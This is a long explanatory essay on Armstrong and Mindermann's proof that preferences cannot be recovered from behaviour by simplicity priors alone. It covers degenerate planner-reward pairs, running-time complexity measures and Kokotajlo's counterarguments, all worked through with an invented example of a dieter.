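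Everitt and colleagues say their theorem is not surprising, since allowing every possible fault leaves effectively no connection between the signal and the truth. The theorem also concerns only the worst case, which might be very improbable. A prior that gave almost no weight to −R would remove most of the danger. In Ann's case, a simplicity prior would have to give −R that little weight. Simplicity priors do overcome most other no-free-lunch results.

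### Three degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann build their degenerate pairs from a few simple parts. The *zero reward* gives every action a score of 0. The *indifferent planner* p_π ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy π. The *greedy planner* p_g takes the action with the highest immediate score. The reward function R_π gives 1 to the action π takes in each state and 0 to every other action.

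They also need a way to reverse a planner. The negative of a planner p, written −p, treats every reward function as p would treat its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). The negative of the greedy planner therefore takes the action with the lowest score.

If π is Ann's policy, three combinations of these parts reproduce it exactly.

| Pair | Reward function | Planner | Implication for a friend |
|---|---|---|---|
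| (p_π, 0) | Everything scores 0 | Follows Ann's timetable whatever the scores | Nothing can help or harm her |
| (p_g, R_π) | Whatever she does scores 1, anything else 0 | Takes the best-scoring action | She never makes a mistake |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Whatever she does scores −1, anything else 0 | Takes the worst-scoring action | Everything she does is a mistake |

The indifferent pair, (p_π, 0), is the creature-of-habit account. In the greedy pair, (p_g, R_π), the planner considers only the next action but still gets the maximum reward of 1 at every step, so this pair describes Ann as perfectly rational. The third pair, (−p_g, −R_π), also fits because its two reversals cancel: −p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π.

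None of the three distinguishes what Ann does on purpose from what she does by mistake, and a friend needs to know the difference to decide whether to lock the tin.

### Why their programs are so short

If a planner and a reward function fit Ann's behaviour, running the planner on the reward function produces her policy. Adding one short instruction to a program for the pair therefore gives a program for her policy, and a few more instructions turn that policy into a degenerate pair.

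To make this exact, Armstrong and Mindermann list six basic operations:

1. Add the zero reward to a planner, which turns p into (p, 0).
2. Add the greedy planner to a reward function, which turns R into (p_g, R).
3. Run a planner on its reward function, which turns (p, R) into the policy p(R).
4. Reverse both parts of a pair, which turns (p, R) into (−p, −R).
5. Turn a policy π into the indifferent planner p_π.
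6. Turn a policy π into the reward function R_π.

Each of these takes little code in an ordinary programming language. The greedy planner, for instance, needs only a loop that looks up each action's score and keeps the best action so far.

Applying operations 3, 5 and 1 in that order turns any pair that fits Ann into the indifferent pair. Operations 3, 6 and 2 turn the original pair into the greedy pair, and adding operation 4 at the end gives the doubly negated pair, (−p_g, −R_π). Operation 4 alone reverses the original pair. A language is *c-reasonable* if none of these four conversions lengthens the shortest program for a pair by more than c bits.

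Every general-purpose language is c-reasonable for some c, because a program can always include the instructions for the conversion. The definition therefore restricts the choice of language only when c is small, and Armstrong and Mindermann leave how small c should be to intuition. A small c excludes the rigged language in which the intended pair has the program "0", because converting that pair into the indifferent pair would lengthen the program enormously.

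Their Proposition 7 states that in a c-reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest pair that fits the policy. The proof takes four steps:

1. Let (p, R) be the simplest pair that produces π, and let m be the length of its program, so that K(p, R) = m.
2. Run p on R to get π, build the indifferent planner from π, and add the zero reward. The result is (p_π, 0).
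3. Because the language is c-reasonable, this conversion adds at most c bits, so K(p_π, 0) ≤ m + c.
4. The indifferent pair also produces π, so its program can't be shorter than m. Its length is therefore between m and m + c.

The same argument covers the other two degenerate pairs, using a different conversion for each. The proof uses no facts about people, so it also applies to a thermostat or a chess program. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann extend the result to complexity measures that also count running time.

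Armstrong remarks that moving complexity from the planner to the reward function, or back, doesn't seem to make the pair more complex overall. People who train machine-learning systems usually encourage simplicity through *regularisation*, which penalises complicated models during training. In a note introducing Armstrong's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah says the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly apply to every such penalty, although he thinks it suggests that they would fail too.

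### Could we just exclude them?

Excluding the three degenerate pairs may not be enough to identify Ann's preferences. A limit on the reward function's complexity would leave the indifferent pair, whose reward function is as simple as possible, and a limit on the planner's complexity would leave the greedy pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex. This would exclude all three pairs but still allow hybrids, such as an account in which Ann acts purely out of habit by day and at night wants exactly what she does. They see no reason to think that a reasonable pair would be simpler than every hybrid.

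A reader of Armstrong's post proposed using everyday observations to reject bad reward functions. For example, someone who picks up a knife in the kitchen and makes a sandwich presumably didn't want to stab himself. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but many of the remaining ones would still be simpler than the right one. The reader answered that a test like this removes large numbers of harmful reward functions at once, and that further tests would remove more. That may be true, but the test assumes that people usually don't do the opposite of what they want. This is a sensible assumption about planners, but it comes from neither the behaviour nor the simplicity prior.

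### The opposite reward is about as simple

Proposition 8 concerns pairs that look much more sensible. Take any pair (p, R) that fits the policy, including the intended one. Its *negated pair*, (−p, −R), also fits, because −p(−R) = p(R) = π. In a c-reasonable language the reversal adds at most c bits, so

K(−p, −R) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

Reversing the negated pair restores the original, so the same inequality holds with the two pairs exchanged:

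K(p, R) ≤ K(−p, −R) + c.

The two lengths therefore differ by at most c bits.

Negating the dieter account makes eating score 1 and refusing −1. Ann now takes the worst-scoring action by day and the best-scoring one at night, so her mistakes happen in the daytime. The programs for the two accounts are nearly identical, but a helper who acts on the wrong one will do as badly as possible, because the policy that maximises −R minimises R.

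The same reversal produces the regret bound, and a simplicity prior does little to rule it out. The negated pair's length is always within c bits of the intended pair's, whether the intended pair is long or short.

### Ann's accounts in bits

We can see how these results affect a prior by assigning lengths to the accounts of Ann. The numbers in this table are invented because nobody can measure the true ones, and a real person's policy would need far more than 40 bits.

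| | Length in bits (invented) | Prior weight relative to the indifferent pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's policy alone | 40 | – |
| Indifferent pair | 45 | 1 |
| Greedy pair | 50 | 1 in 32 |
| Intended pair (the dieter) | 75 | About 1 in 1.07 billion |
| Negated intended pair | 77 | About 1 in 4.3 billion |

Under the universal prior, the odds for the indifferent pair over the intended one are

2^(−45) / 2^(−75) = 2^30,

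or about a billion to one. Watching Ann will never change these odds. The intended pair has odds of only 2² = 4 to 1 over its own negation, and a different language could easily reverse them.

The indifferent pair gives every action a score of 0, so however probable it is, it has no effect on the choices of a helper who maximises expected reward. But the greedy pair does affect them, and it has 2^25 (about 34 million) times the weight of the intended pair. The doubly negated pair would cancel some of that weight, by an amount that depends on a few bits of program length. If the greedy pair still far outweighed the doubly negated pair, the helper would assist Ann in whatever she already does, including eating biscuits at night.

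### Is the intended pair really longer?

The billion-to-one figure depends on the 75 bits assigned to the intended pair, but neither proposition shows that this pair is long. Both propositions would still hold if it were 45 bits long, or if it were the simplest pair. Daniel Kokotajlo later raised the last possibility as an objection.

We can state what the argument still needs more exactly. Any pair determines its policy, so up to a constant,

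K(p, R) = K(π) + the extra information needed to specify the pair once the shortest program for π is known.

In the invented example, this extra information is 5 bits for the indifferent pair and 35 bits for the intended pair. The question is whether a fair account of someone's wants and mistakes requires much information that isn't in a complete record of what the person would do.

In a later post, *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong claims that preferences and biases together contain more information than the full policy. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) illustrates this with a person who bids for milk or dark chocolate in an auction designed to reward honest bids. To add made-up numbers, suppose she bids 8 euros for milk chocolate and 4 for dark. She may prefer milk chocolate and bid honestly, or she may prefer dark chocolate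 and have a bias that swaps her bids. Even a complete list of her bids lacks the one bit of information needed to tell which is true.

One missing bit is much less than 35 bits, and Armstrong and Mindermann can't prove that the amount is large for real people. By a "reasonable" pair they mean one compatible with human judgements about rationality, and nobody has formally defined those judgements. A good definition would probably solve the whole problem, because a computer could then search for the pair that best satisfied it. Without one, they offer three informal arguments.

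The first reason is that human biases are complicated. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. To specify a planner, we need to know the size of the effect for each person and each product, not just that anchoring exists. Armstrong and Mindermann ask, for example, why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People judge one another's mistakes so easily that they may underestimate how much detail such judgements involve. Social skills also come easily to most people but are very hard to write as a program.

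This argument supports the claim that the intended pair needs a long program, but not that it needs a longer program than the policy does. Ann's policy already records how much she would pay for chocolate after seeing any given number. Armstrong and Mindermann recognise this, and say the key question is whether the pair needs information that the policy doesn't contain.

Their second argument is that human judgements about rationality depend on more than the behaviour being judged. The psychologist Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same acts. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices conflict with standard decision theory. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions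 can also change what people say about their own values. A decomposition of Ann's policy therefore contains information about whoever made it, such as their culture, personality and recent conversations. Asking Ann to judge herself doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer also depends on when and how she is asked.

This is the strongest of the three arguments, because each judgement that the behaviour leaves open adds to the length of the pair. Thirty-five independent yes-or-no judgements would add 35 bits. But the studies don't show how many judgements are independent. If one short principle settled thousands of them, the pair would need only the extra bits needed to state that principle. People also agree fairly often about what others want, which is some evidence of shared principles. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this agreement and infer that people share *normative assumptions*,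 which simplicity and observation don't supply. Their inference doesn't establish how many bits these assumptions take up.

The third argument is that people have searched for such a principle for thousands of years without finding one. Philosophers have proposed methods such as John Rawls's *reflective equilibrium*, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two agree. Armstrong and Mindermann say that all such proposals have been disputed and are too vague to apply. Economists' revealed preference theory is explicit, but it treats every failure as a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the long search is weak evidence. A short program can be extremely hard to find, and since no general method can compute K, failing to find one doesn't show that none exists.

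The conclusion is Conjecture 9, that the complexity of a reasonable pair for a human policy is not close to the minimum among pairs that fit that policy. The conjecture is informal because "reasonable" has no formal definition.

### What the reviewers questioned

Three anonymous reviewers assessed Armstrong and Mindermann's paper for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published it in 2018. One praised its quality and originality and suggested only minor corrections. Another complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on people. This criticism doesn't affect the propositions, which hold for any policy, but it is a fair criticism of the informal arguments, which rely on a few studies by other researchers.

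The same reviewer said that specialists already knew about ambiguous rewards and that regularised methods still perform well enough in practice. But the reviewer also said that these methods are usually meant to imitate an agent that does a task well. The indifferent pair imitates Ann perfectly, so successful imitation is not evidence that a method has found what she wants.

The third reviewer gave the most detailed criticism, pointing out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the regret bound. The submitted paper described its version as "analogous", and the reviewer couldn't see how the two differed. Armstrong and Mindermann replied that the earlier work was unrelated to inferring rewards. The reviewer wasn't persuaded, because the planner in their theorem plays the same part as the fault in the reward signal in the earlier one. The reviewer advised them to emphasise the simplicity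 result, which was new. In the published paper, they credit the bound to Everitt and colleagues.

This reviewer also objected to the submitted paper's attempt to prove that the intended pair is complex. The theorem assumed that certain information about the intended pair would add more than 5C bits to a description of the policy, where C is a constant that depends on the language. The reviewer said that the paper hadn't justified this assumption, that the number 5 seemed to be chosen to make the proof work, and that C might be large. The reviewer found the reply's case for the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score, but the final version still presents the claim as a conjecture.

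There is still no stated upper limit on c, and how much the propositions establish depends on its size. Suppose the intended pair is e bits longer than the simplest pair that fits. The indifferent pair is at most c bits longer than the simplest, so its odds over the intended pair are at least 2^(e−c) to 1. In Ann's case, e is 30 if the indifferent pair is the simplest. The odds against the intended pair are then at least a million to one if c = 10, but if c = 40 the propositions don't guarantee that the indifferent pair is more probable. For a real person, c still covers only a few lines of code, whereas e must cover every judgement about which of that person's actions are mistakes. Simplicity could favour the intended pair only if a very short rule settled nearly all of those judgements.

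## Does charging for running time remove the degenerate explanations?

A penalty on running time seems more likely to rule out the greedy pair than the other two degenerate pairs. The greedy pair's reward function has to work out what Ann would do to score even one action, and its planner scores every available action, so with a thousand actions it works out the same decision a thousand times. Armstrong and Mindermann call this very inefficient, and in an appendix they examine whether a measure that counts operations as well as program length would show that the pair is degenerate.

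A reader of Armstrong's post on assigning values to humans similarly suggested that a reasonable pair should be quick to compute, whereas a fully rational planner with every bias turned into a goal would probably be slow. This is plausible for planners that look ahead. If ten actions are available at each step, a planner that considers every sequence of five actions must compare 100,000 sequences. But the greedy pair's planner doesn't need to look ahead, so it only has to compare the ten actions available now.

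### What the repetition costs

Armstrong and Mindermann adapt Kt and KT, which charge for the logarithm of running time and for running time itself, to planner-reward pairs. Write l(p) and l(R) for the lengths of a program for the planner and a program for the reward function, and t for the time it takes to run the planner on the reward function. Then

Kt(p, R) = the smallest l(p) + l(R) + log₂ t,

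KT(p, R) = the smallest l(p) + l(R) + t.

For Ann, we can take t to be the time needed to work out what she does in one state. Using two programs instead of one makes little difference for the degenerate pairs, because one of the programs is always trivial.

If the policy takes t steps and there are n actions, the greedy pair takes about n × t steps. Since log₂(n × t) = log₂ n + log₂ t, the repetition adds log₂ n bits under Kt, regardless of how long the policy takes. Under KT, it adds (n − 1) × t bits. For a policy that takes 100 steps, the repetition adds the following numbers of bits.

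| Available actions | Extra charge under Kt | Extra charge under KT |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 100 bits |
| 1,000 | About 10 bits | 99,900 bits |
| 1,000,000 | About 20 bits | About 100 million bits |

So Kt barely penalises the repetition. The penalty is log₂ n bits, the same number needed to pick one action from a list of n. It becomes large only when a single action is long and complicated, such as writing a whole letter. Schmidhuber's prior also penalises the logarithm of time and adds the same few bits. Of these measures, only KT might remove the degenerate explanations.

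### Proposition 10 and the two wrappers

Armstrong and Mindermann then show how to avoid the repetition altogether. Their Proposition 10 extends the earlier result about the three degenerate pairs from length alone to Kt and KT. The extension needs no new assumption for the indifferent pair, because the program for the zero reward is trivial and the planner never calls it. The pair therefore takes about as long to run as the policy.

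For the other two pairs, Proposition 10 needs to assume that a planner can read the source code of the program that computes the reward function. Ordinarily, a planner can only submit a state and an action to the reward function and get a score back. The proof uses the source code in two small programs, called W and W′.

W turns any program α for a policy into a program for a reward function:

1. Take a state s and an action a.
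2. Run α on s to find out which action the policy takes.
3. Return 1 if that action is a, and 0 otherwise.

Applied to the program for Ann's policy, W produces the greedy pair's reward function. W′ replaces the greedy planner:

1. Take a state s and the source code β of a reward program.
2. Check whether β is some program α wrapped in W.
3. If it is, run α on s once and output the result.
4. If it isn't, run the ordinary greedy planner on β.

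At noon, the ordinary greedy planner would run Ann's timetable twice, once to score eating and once to score refusing, and then choose refusing. W′ detects the wrapper, takes the timetable out, runs it once and outputs "refuse".

W gives a score of 1 only to the action that α outputs, so that action always has the best score. Even with the shortcut, W′ therefore chooses the same action as the greedy planner for every reward function. Both wrappers are short, and checking for W takes a few steps however long the timetable is, because W is a fixed piece of text. The pair's total is therefore only slightly higher than the policy's under either measure. The same trick works for the doubly negated pair, with the signs reversed. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch this proof and don't quantify the increase.

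### When the planner can't read the code

Proposition 10 covers only the indifferent pair when there is no access to the source code. That still prevents Kt and KT from singling out the intended pair, but it would be much less worrying, because the indifferent pair doesn't affect what a helper does. If KT eliminated the other two degenerate pairs, the helper's choices would depend on whichever explanations came next, and some of those might be sensible.

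However, a small change to the reward function removes most of the repetition even if the planner can only look up scores. Suppose there are a thousand numbered actions and Ann's choice in some state is number 417. The reward function gives 1 to action 417 and 0.000417 to all the others, so every other action's score contains the number of Ann's choice. The planner looks up the score of the first action on the list, reads off 417, and looks up the score of action 417. That score is 1, the highest allowed, so the planner can stop. If the second score were anything else, the planner would go through the whole list as usual, so it still picks a best-scoring action for every reward function.

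This version runs the policy at most twice instead of a thousand times. If the policy takes 100 steps, the KT complexity added by repetition falls from 99,900 bits to 100, plus the few bits and steps needed to handle the code numbers. The reward function is still useless, because everything Ann does still counts as exactly what she wanted. So the assumption about source code makes the proof neater, but the greedy pair's KT complexity stays low without it.

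### Ann's accounts with running times

We now add invented running times to Ann's invented program lengths. Suppose the indifferent pair takes 100 steps to produce a decision. The greedy pair takes 200 because it runs the policy for each of the two actions. The intended pair takes 10,000 because its planner compares the options and then applies Ann's evening lapse.

| Pair | Length in bits | Steps | Kt | KT |
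|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 45 | 100 | 51.6 | 145 |
| Greedy | 50 | 200 | 57.6 | 250 |
| Intended (the dieter) | 75 | 10,000 | 88.3 | 10,075 |
| Negated intended | 77 | 10,000 | 90.3 | 10,077 |

Kt makes the intended pair even less likely. It takes a hundred times as long to run as the indifferent pair, so the odds against it grow a hundredfold, from about a billion to one to about 107 billion to one. Compared with the greedy pair, the odds against it grow from about 34 million to one to about 1.7 billion to one. Under KT, it is 9,930 bits worse than the indifferent pair and 9,825 bits worse than the greedy one.

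Charging for running time makes the greedy pair less probable relative to the indifferent pair. The odds in favour of the indifferent pair rise from 32 to 1 on length alone to 64 to 1 under Kt and 2^105 to 1 under KT. But the charge doesn't help the intended pair, which is slower than both.

These results depend on the number of actions. Suppose Ann has many more options, but the intended planner considers only a few of them and still takes 10,000 steps. The ordinary greedy pair needs another 100 steps for each option. Under KT, it starts to score worse than the intended pair at about 100 options, and with 1,000 options it is almost 90,000 bits worse. Charging for running time therefore works as hoped against this version of the pair. Under Kt, the greedy pair would not fall behind until Ann had about 3.4 billion options. And if wrapping adds, say, 20 bits and reduces the greedy pair's time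 to 110 steps, its KT score is 180 however many options Ann has.

A time charge also does little to separate the intended pair from its negation, because reversing both parts adds no steps. In the table, the intended pair leads by two bits on all three measures. So even if KT eliminated every degenerate pair, a helper would have odds of only 4 to 1 that it was not working directly against Ann.

### Why no charge for producing behaviour can help

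The wrappers suggest that the trouble doesn't depend on the details of Kt or KT, and the earlier proof for length alone confirms this, because it used only two facts. The first is that running any pair that fits Ann's behaviour is one way of computing her policy. The second is that a few fixed instructions turn the simplest way of computing her policy into the indifferent pair. The indifferent pair is therefore at most a small constant more complex than any other pair that fits.

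The argument works for any measure that counts only the resources used to produce the behaviour, as long as adding a few fixed instructions increases the measure by only a small fixed amount. The measure can weigh program length against running time in any way, and it can also count memory or electricity.

It also applies to deadlines, such as the few seconds in which Ann decides. A limit of 5,000 steps would reject the intended pair as described above and keep the indifferent one. But if the intended pair meets a deadline, so does an indifferent pair built from the same computation, unless its few extra instructions take it over the limit.

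Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that similar tricks seem possible for many other complexity measures, and that simplicity of any form therefore doesn't seem to be enough. The argument above justifies a firmer conclusion for measures that charge only for behaviour. Under these measures, the intended pair can at best tie with the indifferent pair, to within a small constant, so charging for time can't give it a clear advantage.

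### Measures that depend on more than behaviour

To escape this argument, a measure has to depend on something other than the policy and how hard it is to compute. One candidate is the computation inside the person's head. In another appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a full house and is deciding whether to call or fold against Bob. Only one possible hand beats hers, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, and two reward functions that are exact opposites in this hand could each explain why. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably can't beat her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have concluded from his confidence that he will win, and be calling to flatter him with a big win.

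Armstrong and Mindermann write out a short program for each version. One estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. A charge for length or time gives no reason to favour the right one, but someone who could read the program in Alice's head might be able to tell which one she was running. This only works if a variable that looks like "chance of winning" stands for that. The variables in a human brain are not labelled, so the observer would first have to work out what each one means. An observer who required a pair to match the brain's own computation would be using more evidence than behaviour, and the indifferent pair would no longer fit automatically.

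Other measures score how well the person achieves the supposed goal. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still learning how to get what they want. One of its models assumes the person is a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall compared with the best fixed course of action shrinks towards zero over time. This assumption excludes the doubly negated pair, in which Ann always does the worst thing possible, however short and fast the pair's program is. On its own, the assumption does not exclude the zero reward, because there is no shortfall when every action scores 0.

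Economists who estimate preferences from choices also rely on assumptions about the person. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of their methods and those of machine learning, treats a policy as the result of three things: the person's rewards, their beliefs about what will happen, and how much they discount the future. Without further restrictions, the policy doesn't determine all three. One common restriction is rational expectations, the assumption that people's beliefs about what will happen are correct. Another fixes the reward for one action in each state, which leaves as many unknown rewards as there are free numbers in the policy.

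Ann has four unknown rewards, for eating and for refusing by day and at night, but her policy consists of only two numbers, the probability that she eats by day and the probability that she eats at night. Setting the reward for refusing to 0 in both states leaves two unknowns, so the equations have a single solution. This is the solution that noisy rationality gave earlier, in which Ann dislikes biscuits by day and likes them at night. The restriction produces a definite answer by assuming that she has no systematic weakness in the evenings, so it can't help anyone discover whether she has one.

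### Charging the planner and the reward function separately

Some proposed repairs keep simplicity but apply it separately to the two parts of a pair. Limiting the complexity of only one part still allows either the indifferent pair or the greedy pair. Weighting the two parts differently, for instance by counting each bit of the reward function as three bits, also fails. The two parts together must contain enough information to produce Ann's policy, so no pair can have a total weighted length much less than the length of the policy multiplied by the lower weight. The indifferent pair puts nearly all of this information into the planner, and the greedy pair puts nearly all of it into the reward function. Whichever part has the lower weight, one of these pairs comes close to the minimum.

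The proposal to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex rules out some pairs rather than penalising them, so the general argument doesn't apply directly. But it still allows the hybrids mentioned earlier, which use the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in others. Changing the rule for sorting states shifts complexity between the planner and the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that such a hybrid may not be the simplest pair that meets the requirement.

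A different construction meets the requirement while adding very little length or running time. Suppose the shortest program for Ann's policy is 40 bits long. The planner stores the first 20 bits, and the reward function gives every action in every state the same score, a number between 0 and 1 whose binary digits are the other 20 bits. The planner reads the score, joins the two halves and runs the program. This pair is exactly balanced, only a few instructions longer than the policy, and hardly slower to run. Splitting the program at a different point gives any other proportion. The score has nothing to do with biscuits, and because it is the same for every action, this explanation also gives Ann no preferences.

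Requiring complexity to be balanced between the planner and the reward may also exclude the right answer. It would reject the dieter account, which has almost all its complexity in the planner. Many people may well have simple wants and complicated ways of failing to satisfy them, or the other way round. Armstrong and Mindermann say that most suggestions of this kind they have heard come from a wish to avoid the result, not from a principled understanding of planners and rewards.

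One reader of Armstrong's post proposed a complete scoring rule for pairs of a planner and a reward function. The rule starts from a list of things people did and things they didn't do. A pair gains points if it predicts this list, and if its reward function gives high scores to the things people did and low scores to the things they didn't do. It loses points for the complexity of the planner and of the reward function. The reader would give large weights to prediction and to the complexity of the reward function, and smaller weights to the other two terms.

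We can test this rule on thirty daytime refusals and thirty night-time biscuits, counting the option Ann passed up each time as something she didn't do. The dieter's reward function gives 1 to refusing and −1 to eating. By day it earns 30 points for the refusals and another 30 for the biscuits Ann didn't eat, and at night it loses the same 60, for a total of 0. The biscuit lover's reward function also gets 0. A reward function that gives 1 to whatever Ann does and −1 to the alternative gets the full 120. The zero reward gets 0 too, but it is simpler than the dieter's reward function, and its planner can predict everything Ann does while being penalised at the low rate for planners. Depending on the exact weights, the rule will therefore tend to choose either a reward function that rewards everything Ann does or one on which she wants nothing. The dieter's reward function gains nothing from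 the one term meant to detect preferences, because that term counts every biscuit Ann eats at night as evidence that she wanted it.

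## Could the intended explanation still be the cheapest one?

If a measure counts only what it takes to produce behaviour, the intended pair can at best match the degenerate pairs, to within a few instructions. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who trained in philosophy, argued in an online reply to Armstrong and Mindermann that their paper does not rule out such a tie, or even a slightly better score for the intended pair.

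Each degenerate pair contains Ann's policy, and its program is short only if it builds that policy with as little code as possible. The proofs don't establish what the shortest program for the policy is. It might be one that defines what Ann wants and how she plans and slips, then runs the planner on the reward function. If so, the program for the indifferent pair would work out Ann's policy in the same way, wrap the result and attach a reward of zero. It would contain the whole intended pair plus the instructions for wrapping it, so a search that tried shorter programs first would find the intended pair first.

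Under Kokotajlo's *Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis*, the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the policy. He also suggests a speed-prior version, in which the intended pair is the best way to generate the policy when running time counts as well as simplicity. He says he doesn't believe the hypothesis and suspects that Occam's razor fails for other reasons, but he claims that Armstrong and Mindermann have given very little evidence against the hypothesis.

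The published paper makes this gap easy to miss. Armstrong and Mindermann start their main argument with an informal theorem that some degenerate pairs are less complex than a reasonable pair, although that claim rests on Conjecture 9. In a short talk, Armstrong says that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational". If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, that explanation is close to the simplest, but not the simplest.

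### What the hypothesis would achieve

Suppose the hypothesis holds for Ann, and the dieter account takes 40 bits instead of 75. The table keeps the invented lengths used earlier for the indifferent and greedy pairs and adds one for the doubly negated pair. The shares assume that these five pairs are the only candidates.

| Pair | Length if the hypothesis is false | Share of the prior | Length if it is true | Share of the prior |
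|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended (the dieter) | 75 | About 1 in 1.1 billion | 40 | 78% |
| Negated intended | 77 | About 1 in 4.5 billion | 42 | 19% |
| Indifferent | 45 | 96% | 45 | 2.4% |
| Greedy | 50 | 3% | 50 | 0.08% |
| Doubly negated | 52 | 0.8% | 52 | 0.02% |

Armstrong and Mindermann call two pairs "of comparable complexity" if their lengths differ by at most c bits. Kokotajlo objects that similar complexity is very different from the same complexity. He is right when complexity sets a prior, because each extra bit halves a pair's probability. If the dieter account is five bits shorter than the indifferent pair, its prior odds are 32 to 1.

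But the intended pair's lead can't be much bigger than that. The degenerate pairs are at most c bits longer than the simplest pair, so the odds favour the intended pair over each of them by at most 2^c to 1, and changing the programming language could remove that advantage. If the hypothesis is false, the odds against the intended pair have no such limit.

The negated pair remains a problem even if the hypothesis is true. A helper who adopted the shortest account would get Ann right, but one who weighed all the accounts would still assign about a one-in-five chance to her wanting the opposite. The two-bit lead in the table may also be too large. The negation only swaps eating with refusing and best with worst, so in some languages the two programs would be the same length. Any plan would then have an expected reward of zero across these two accounts, because its gain under one would equal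 its loss under the other.

Kokotajlo replied that if this counted against Occam's razor here, it would count against it everywhere, since anyone can reverse two parts of a theory so that the changes cancel. Armstrong answered that Occam's razor does work elsewhere, which shows that this problem is different. Neither quite explained the difference, but electric charge makes it clear. Physicists could call electrons positive and protons negative, reverse the electric and magnetic fields to match, and make the same predictions. Occam's razor can't choose between these conventions, but it doesn't need to, because the choice doesn't affect what anyone does. The sign of R does need to be settled, because it determines what a helper does for Ann.

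Another commenter gave a statistical reason to doubt the hypothesis. Many decompositions are probably about as complex as the correct one. If there are N of them, the chance that the correct one is the simplest is about 1/N, which is close to zero. Kokotajlo answered that choosing by Occam's razor isn't random. Many of those rivals are a sensible theory with an unobtrusive twist, and a program for the twisted version has to describe the original first.

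We can check this by counting. Suppose a single bit after each theory indicates whether a twist follows. Each k-bit twist reduces the weight by a factor of 2^k, and there are at most 2^k such twists. If the descriptions of twists are self-delimiting, twists of all lengths together have no more weight than the plain theory. So Kokotajlo's answer works against rivals that are twists on the intended pair. The same argument would count against his answer if the intended pair were itself a twist on something simpler, for example if it were a bare generator of the policy with labels added to say which parts are wants.

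### The parallel with physics

Kokotajlo also argues that Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning proves too much, because it applies equally to physics. If C is the initial conditions of the universe, L is the laws that turn them into everything that follows, and E is the complete sequence of events, then L(C) = E. This has the same form as p(R) = π and allows the same kinds of degenerate solution. One starts from an empty void and has a single law, that E happens. Another puts all of E into the initial conditions and has laws that do nothing. Both can use the true laws and initial conditions to specify E, so both are nearly as short as the simplest solution.

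The three informal arguments seem to apply to the laws of physics as well. These laws are complicated, and Kokotajlo guesses that they would fill at least a page of code. Even a complete record of events wouldn't settle every question about them, such as whether they include a clause that creates infinite energy in a rare interaction that never happens. Physicists have also searched for them for a long time without finishing. But few philosophers of science would conclude from this that we can't find the laws of nature using Occam's razor.

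Kokotajlo argues that physicists need more than a pair that produces E, because they also want to know what would have happened if things had been different. His example is whether anyone would have launched a nuclear weapon if the launch codes had appeared on the internet. If the only law is that E happens, then E happens whatever the initial conditions, so publishing the codes looks harmless. The commenter who made the 1/N argument accepted this, and thought that a search guided only by complexity and accuracy would probably find laws that are useless for such questions. If the search did find useful laws, the commenter would take that as a sign that physics really does follow some simple rule that stays the same whatever the initial state.

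However, the parallel compares two different kinds of record. E contains only what actually happened, whereas Ann's policy covers what she would do in every state, including states she never enters. The equivalent in physics would be a list of what follows from every possible initial condition, and that list is just L. Anyone who had it could answer the question about the launch codes and see that the law that E always happens is false. But Ann's complete policy still doesn't show whether she is a dieter or a biscuit lover. Armstrong made much the same point when he said that physicists with unlimited reasoning power and infinite data could solve their problem, but people inferring preferences would still have decisions to make.

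Another commenter explained the difference in terms of inputs and outputs. The history of the world shows the same laws acting on a vast number of states, so an observer can learn what the laws do. To learn what Ann's planner does in the same way, we would have to give it many different reward functions and see which policies it produced. But we see only one policy and no reward functions.

The parallel weakens the three informal arguments, because complexity, open questions and a long search are all compatible with the true explanation being the simplest. But it gives us no reason to think that simplicity can recover preferences.

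### Does the intended pair carry extra information?

In the comments, Armstrong relied mainly on a more precise version of the argument that a pair contains more information than the policy. Any planner-reward pair determines a *bias function*, which gives how far the person's action in each state falls short of the best one. The shortfall is always 0 for the indifferent and greedy pairs, and always 1 for the doubly negated pair. For the dieter, it is 0 by day and 2 at night.

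A real person's bias function would be far more complicated. For instance, it would have to count it as a mistake when someone pays more for chocolate because they saw an irrelevant high number, but not when they pay more because the chocolate tastes better. A program for the intended pair has to contain enough information to generate both the policy and this function.

Armstrong compared this to two zip files, each compressed as far as possible. File 1 unpacks to a picture, which stands for the policy. File 2 unpacks to the same picture plus another detailed one, which stands for the bias function. If the added picture is even slightly independent of the original, file 2 must be larger.

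The comparison depends on that independence. If the added picture is the photographic negative of the original, it is just as detailed, but file 2 needs only a short extra instruction to produce it. Kokotajlo therefore said that the comparison begs the question. Under his hypothesis, the shortest program for the policy already contains the planner and the reward function, and the bias function follows from those. Armstrong agreed that some simple route from the policy to the bias function might exist, but said that this claim needs support and that the failure to find such a route so far is evidence against it. Earlier in the exchange, he had asserted without argument that the simplest program for a policy doesn't work by building two pieces and combining them, which is the point Kokotajlo disputes.

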